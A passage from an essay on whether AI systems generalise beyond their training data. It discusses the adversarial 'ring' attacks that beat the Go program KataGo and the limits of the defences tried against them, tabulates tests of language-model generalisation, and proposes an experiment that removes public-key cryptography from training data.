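If failure on altered problems counts against language models, it should also count against self-taught game programs. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person, learned by self-play with a method based on AlphaGo Zero's. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although ordinary amateurs could beat this opponent.

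In Go, a group of stones dies when the other side has occupied every empty point next to it. The strategy was to let KataGo form a ring around some of the opponent's stones, then slowly enclose the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, learned the strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help. It also worked against other Go programs that had learned by self-play.

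The repairs have had limited success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the trick, having it play repeated rounds against newly trained attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat the three defended programs in 91%, 81% and 78% of games, mostly with new versions of the ring.

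KataGo had evidently not learned a fully general idea of when a group is safe. Rings of this kind rarely arise when two strong programs play each other, so self-play did little to correct its mistakes about them. AlphaZero's training had the same limitation, although nobody outside DeepMind has been able to test it in this way.

Still, the losses do not show that such programs only store positions, since KataGo also beats professionals in positions that are new to it. Professionals have learned better moves from programs of the same family as those that lose to the ring. So a system can discover things that experts did not know and still fail at something a beginner sees. If failing an altered problem showed that a language model had learned nothing, losing to the ring would show the same about KataGo.

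People have blind spots too, and some optical illusions still fool them after an explanation. But a professional who lost two games to the ring would look out for it in the third. KataGo's parameters don't change between games, and further training only partly fixed the fault. By the stricter standard, that slow recovery is stronger evidence than the first defeat.

### What each test shows so far

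| Test | Memoriser | Generaliser | Stricter learner | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions | Fails | Passes | Passes | Leading language models do more than memorise |
| Contamination audit | Reproduces the test | Has no need to | Has no need to | Some published scores partly reflect recall |
| Altered numbers or rules | Fails | Copes with new numbers, may fail with new rules | Copes with both | GPT-4 was a mixture in 2023; the best models of 2026 withstand changes of layout |
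| Skill-Mix | Fails | Passes | Passes | GPT-4 probably made new combinations, but in few cases |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Fails | Passes if the games resemble practice | Passes | GPT-6 Astra passes with a suitable harness; its practice is unknown |
| Tracing to data | Depends on documents with the answer | Depends on documents with the method | Needs neither | Answers for facts, methods for simple mathematics |
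| Probing and intervention | No working model of the situation | Local rules or a partial model | A model that survives unusual cases | Networks use internal models, often patchy ones |
| Odd opponents in Go | Loses | Loses where play is unlike practice | Soon adapts | Superhuman programs generalise widely, with serious gaps |

### Removing a body of knowledge

Outsiders don't know what commercial language models' training data contained, which is a problem for all these tests. In the most decisive experiment, researchers would remove a body of knowledge from the data, train a model from scratch on the rest, and test whether it can find what they removed. Small versions of this experiment already exist. In one, a network learned addition modulo 113 from only 30% of the sums. AlphaZero was a large version, since its training left out all human chess.

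Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has suggested training a system only on what people knew around 1900 and seeing whether it arrives at relativity. Such a model would have far less text than a modern one, so it might fail only because it was weak. It would be easier to remove a single subject from modern data. Public-key cryptography, which includes ways for two strangers to agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap, would be suitable. Researchers first published a method in 1976, and it relies on the arithmetic of remainders, which mathematicians had known for centuries. Finding it requires reasoning but no laboratory experiments. A program can check that both parties end up with the same secret, and cryptographers can try to break the method.

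The experiment would have five steps.

1. Remove every document and program that describes or uses the subject.
2. Train one model on what is left and a twin on the complete data. If the twin cannot explain the subject, models of that size are too weak for the test.
3. Check the removal by asking the first model about the subject directly, and by measuring whether it predicts the removed documents suspiciously well.
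4. State the problem without hints, fix the number of attempts in advance and publish all of them.
5. Repeat the experiment with neighbouring subjects removed as well.

A model that only memorises fails every version of the test. One that generalises may succeed while related ideas remain in the data, by combining them. One that learns in the stricter sense would still succeed after researchers had removed those ideas too. The point at which a model starts to fail would therefore measure how far it can go beyond what people gave it. Testing the model before and after reinforcement learning, with many attempts each time, would also show which stage of training was responsible for its success. Neither the Erdős test nor the dispute about sharpening has settled that question.

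The hardest part is removing the subject from the training data. If ten million documents touch on it and a filter catches 99.9% of them, ten thousand remain. Asking for a method by which strangers could agree on a secret in the open also implies that one exists, an idea nobody had published before the 1970s. A stricter version of the test would ask only for new ideas about secret messages.

If a model succeeded with clean data, that would refute mirroring more thoroughly than solving any conjecture, because everyone could inspect its training data. A failure would be less conclusive. Human mathematicians had the necessary arithmetic for centuries without publishing the method, and nobody concludes that they could not learn. A failure would be stronger evidence if larger models also failed, with more attempts and fewer neighbouring subjects removed. Each version needs a complete training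 run, so the experiment is affordable for small models but extremely expensive for the largest ones, which people most want to know about.
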